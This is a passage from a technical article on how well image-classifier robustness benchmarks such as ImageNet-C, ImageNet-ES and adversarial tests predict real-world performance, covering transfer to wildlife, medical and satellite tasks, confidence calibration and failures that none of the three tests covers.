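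It is less clear than for blur whether a gain on ImageNet-C carries over to these photographs. When Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, adding AugMix and DeepAugment to simpler colour changes raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Yet in the table, the ResNet-50 with both methods does far better than the ordinary one. The fine-tuning used pictures matching only 1,000 originals, which may be too few for the methods to help. The augmented network in the table also had more training data, so its lead cannot be credited to augmentation alone. In the same fine-tuning experiment, replacing half of the training pictures with real camera shots raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8% and on ImageNet-C from 51.0% to 51.8%.

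Room lighting affects a screen less than a solid object because a screen gives off its own light. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore made a second set of 192,000 photographs under six kinds of lighting. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), this set is the more realistic of the two because it shows printed pictures instead of a screen.

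Both sets start from well-composed pictures. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) used 8,900 phone photographs taken by people who wanted to know what was in front of them. Crowd workers had described the flaws in 7,147 of these.

| Flaw | Photographs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poor framing | 3,755 | 53% |
| Blur | 2,528 | 35% |
| Rotated view | 1,112 | 16% |
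| Too bright | 320 | 4% |
| Too dark | 287 | 4% |
| Object obscured | 169 | 2% |
| At least one of these | 5,193 | 73% |

Bafghi and Gurari tested 100 ImageNet models on photographs taken by blind people, counting any valid label as correct, and found that the models struggled on the flawed ones. Poor framing was the most common flaw, but ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions include neither poor framing nor rotation, and its brightness corruption never darkens an image. A developer of an app for blind people would learn something from the ImageNet-C blur scores but very little from the average, because only four of the 15 corruptions are blurs.

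### Wildlife, medicine and satellites

An applied task usually has its own classes, so developers take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on their own labelled images. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, did this with 19 networks, from AlexNet (56.5% accuracy on ImageNet) to EfficientNet-B4 (83.4%), on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They tuned the training settings separately for each network and dataset.

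The table compares EfficientNet-B4 with VGG-16, a design from 2014 that scores 73.4% on ImageNet. The slope, fitted to the networks that score above 70% on ImageNet, is the number of points a network gains on the task for each extra point on ImageNet. All scores are out of 100. Kappa measures agreement with doctors' grades, F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and AUC is the chance that the network gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one.

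| Dataset | Task | Score | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B4 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | 15 kinds of animal | Accuracy | 75.9 | 73.5 | 0.11 |
| APTOS 2019 | Five grades of diabetic eye disease | Kappa | 92.9 | 92.1 | 0.01 |
| Human Protein Atlas | 28 protein classes under a microscope | F1 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 0.29 |
| SIIM-ISIC | Melanoma or harmless | AUC | 95.3 | 95.5 | 0.05 |
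| Cassava | Healthy leaf or one of four diseases | Accuracy | 88.5 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
| EuroSAT | Ten types of land use from satellites | Accuracy | 98.9 | 98.7 | 0.00 |

VGG-16 is ten points worse than EfficientNet-B4 on ImageNet but beats it on four of the six tasks, two of them by tiny margins. Early progress on ImageNet did help, as AlexNet scores only 63.6% on the camera traps and 38.5 on the protein images. Above 70% ImageNet accuracy, further gains clearly help only on those two datasets, and even on the protein images ten more points on ImageNet correspond to about three on the task. The protein result is odd, since microscope images look much less like ImageNet than photographs of leaves do. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger networks help where a task still has much room for improvement. Each slope is estimated from only 14 networks, so the exact values are uncertain.

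No network could gain much on the satellite task because it is nearly solved, but that does not explain the results on the eye scans. With larger input images, stronger augmentation and extra scans, a ResNet-50 scored 0.896 on the competition's hidden test images, while the winning entry scored 0.936. Under the same conditions, a ResNet-152 scored 0.890, so the better ImageNet architecture did not close the gap.

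Kornblith had earlier found that ImageNet accuracy predicts results on other datasets well, but all 12 of those datasets came from the web. Fang's team repeated Kornblith's CIFAR-10 experiment in their own set-up and also found a strong relationship, so the two studies' results differ because of the datasets, and probably because of where the images come from. This also explains why Fang's result does not contradict the linear relationships that Miller's team found. Miller's shifted test sets mostly keep the original classes and need no further training, whereas an applied task changes both the images and what the model must predict.

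Robustness methods didn't reliably help either. A ResNet-50 pre-trained with AugMix, which lowers error on ImageNet-C considerably, scored 71.6% on the camera traps, against 72.0% for one with ordinary pre-training. The largest CLIP model that Fang's team tried beat all 19 networks on all six tasks, but it was also bigger and used larger input images. When the team compared CLIP and ImageNet training in a ResNet-50, CLIP was better on three tasks and worse on three.

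Newer results are similar. *BioBench* (Stevens, 2025) tested 46 models on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying plankton, fungi and individual beluga whales. For each task, it trained a simple classifier on each network's features and left the network unchanged. ImageNet accuracy accounted for 34% of the variation in average score, with an interval from 20% to 58%. BioCLIP, a model trained on pictures of living things, scores 25 points lower than a large CLIP model on ImageNet but higher on fungi, at 40.6 against 27.7.

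Among models above 75% on ImageNet, the Spearman rank correlation between ImageNet and ecology scores was 0.42. Stevens uses the formula $\tfrac12(1-\rho)$ to estimate a 30% chance that the model with the higher ImageNet score does worse on ecology. That formula is exact for Kendall's tau, not Spearman's correlation. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the chance is closer to 36%.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 architectures for which the PyTorch library offers an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always scored higher on ImageNet, but for some architectures the older ones worked better on datasets with other classes. Chou and colleagues could often tell which set would work better on those datasets from the network's features on ImageNet images. The weights that transferred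 badly tended to represent the images of each class in fewer dimensions.

### Four rankings of the same medical classifiers

Fang's team measured only ordinary accuracy. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) tested the same classifiers on clean, corrupted and attacked versions of the same medical images. They trained four small networks from scratch on seven sets of images, including blood cells, chest X-rays, skin lesions and retinal scans, with only 50 training images per class. They repeated each training run five times.

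The corruptions were noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and blanked-out patches. The attacks were FGSM and ten-step PGD, each averaged over budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. The table gives each network's average rank over the seven datasets, where 1 is best.

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
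| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

The networks rank in the same order on clean and corrupted images. That order changes under the attacks, and it also differs between the two attacks, with ABMIL last under FGSM and first under PGD. ABMIL keeps 31% of its clean score under FGSM and 30% under PGD, while ZACH-ViT keeps 23% and 18%. Testing with FGSM alone therefore makes the other networks look more robust than they are.

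ABMIL's first place is also partly due to its low clean score, which leaves less room for a drop. On blood cells its F1 falls from 0.23 on clean images to 0.10 under PGD, while TransMIL's falls from 0.63 to 0.11. On retinal scans all four networks score 0.04 or less under PGD, so the ranking there compares networks that have all failed. On abdominal scans ABMIL leads Minimal-ViT by 0.065 to 0.060, a gap well within the variation between training runs. A hospital choosing among these networks would do better to use the clean and corrupted scores. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero likewise consider blur, noise and compression more likely causes of failure in clinics than a deliberate attack.

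### Confidence

Top-1 accuracy, mean corruption error and accuracy under FGSM measure only whether a classifier's first choice is right. A classifier that is wrong with 35% confidence therefore gets the same score as one that is wrong with 99% confidence, but the first is safer because software can pass its low-confidence predictions to a person.

Confidence here means the probability that a classifier gives its first choice. A classifier is well calibrated if this matches its hit rate, so that it is right on about 80% of the images to which it assigns 80%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts images into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

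$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of images in group $b$ and $n$ the total. Here is an invented case with 100 photographs, first sharp and then blurred, in which the classifier's confidence stays the same.

| Confidence | Photographs | Correct when sharp | Correct when blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 30 |
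| 60% | 50 | 30 | 15 |

On the sharp photographs, the hit rates are 90% and 60%, and the calibration error is zero. On the blurred ones, they are 60% and 30%, so the error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.3. If the software accepts any answer above 80% confidence and sends the rest to a person, 5 of its 50 automatic answers are wrong on the sharp photographs and 20 are wrong on the blurred ones, but its own records would not show the change.

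Classifiers usually become less confident on corrupted images, but often not by enough. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of estimating confidence on such images. Calibration got worse with every method as the corruption became stronger. Adjusting a trained network's confidence using clean images did not keep it well calibrated under corruption. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best.

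Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, asked whether measurements on clean training data can predict which network will lose most accuracy on corrupted images. They trained many versions of three small network designs on CIFAR-10. Calibration error was a useful signal in only some conditions. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the input, the same gradient FGSM uses, was one of the better single signals. No kind of measurement was reliable in every condition.

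Badly calibrated confidence can still help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In the invented case, the classifier is right twice as often on the blurred photographs where it is more confident. Baek and colleagues tested three networks on ImageNet-ES and found that correct answers tended to come with higher confidence than wrong ones. They used this to build a camera control that takes several shots at different settings and keeps the one that makes the network most confident. They report accuracy gains of up to 47.58% without changing the network.

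### Failures that none of the three tests contains

In tests with ImageNetV2, ImageNet-C and FGSM, the correct answer is supposed to be one of the 1,000 classes. A camera in use will also capture things that belong to none of them. An ordinary classifier must still name a class, so it cannot be right on, for example, the 3.8% of original validation images in which Volkov's team found no ImageNet object. The first ImageNet-ES study compared five detectors built to flag such images. ViM, one of the newest, was the best at spotting unknown classes in five other image collections. But it was one of the two worst at separating right answers from wrong ones on ImageNet-ES, where the classes are familiar and only the light and camera change. ViM accepted many photographs taken at settings where the classifier got almost everything wrong. The oldest method, which uses only the classifier's confidence,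 did better there. Baek and colleagues found no detector that did well at both tasks.

Classifiers can also rely on an object's surroundings. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* attributes part of current models' accuracy to features peculiar to ImageNet that people don't notice. Reliance on backgrounds may explain part of EVA-G's 47-point lead over the average person on the shape-covered pictures in LAION-C, though that test doesn't isolate the effect. ImageNetV2 won't expose this reliance if its backgrounds resemble ImageNet's, and ImageNet-C corrupts the object and the background together.

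Accuracy can also fall when photographs come from a new country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to sort shopfronts from Google Street View into 20 types of business, using pictures from the United States, Mexico and Canada. Its error was 27.2% on new pictures from those countries, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix, the best of the four augmentation methods they tried, only reduced the error on French pictures to 55.4%. The older camera is the kind of change that ImageNet-C imitates, and it raised the error by only 1.4 percentage points. ImageNet-C's blur and noise settings do not reproduce the differences in how French shopfronts look.

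The same team also found that, on the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of the original photographs but 63.9% of the renditions. They then tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of partly hidden garments. It scored 77.6 out of 100 on similar pictures and 41.2 when most of the garment was hidden. Extra training data raised the lower score by less than two points.
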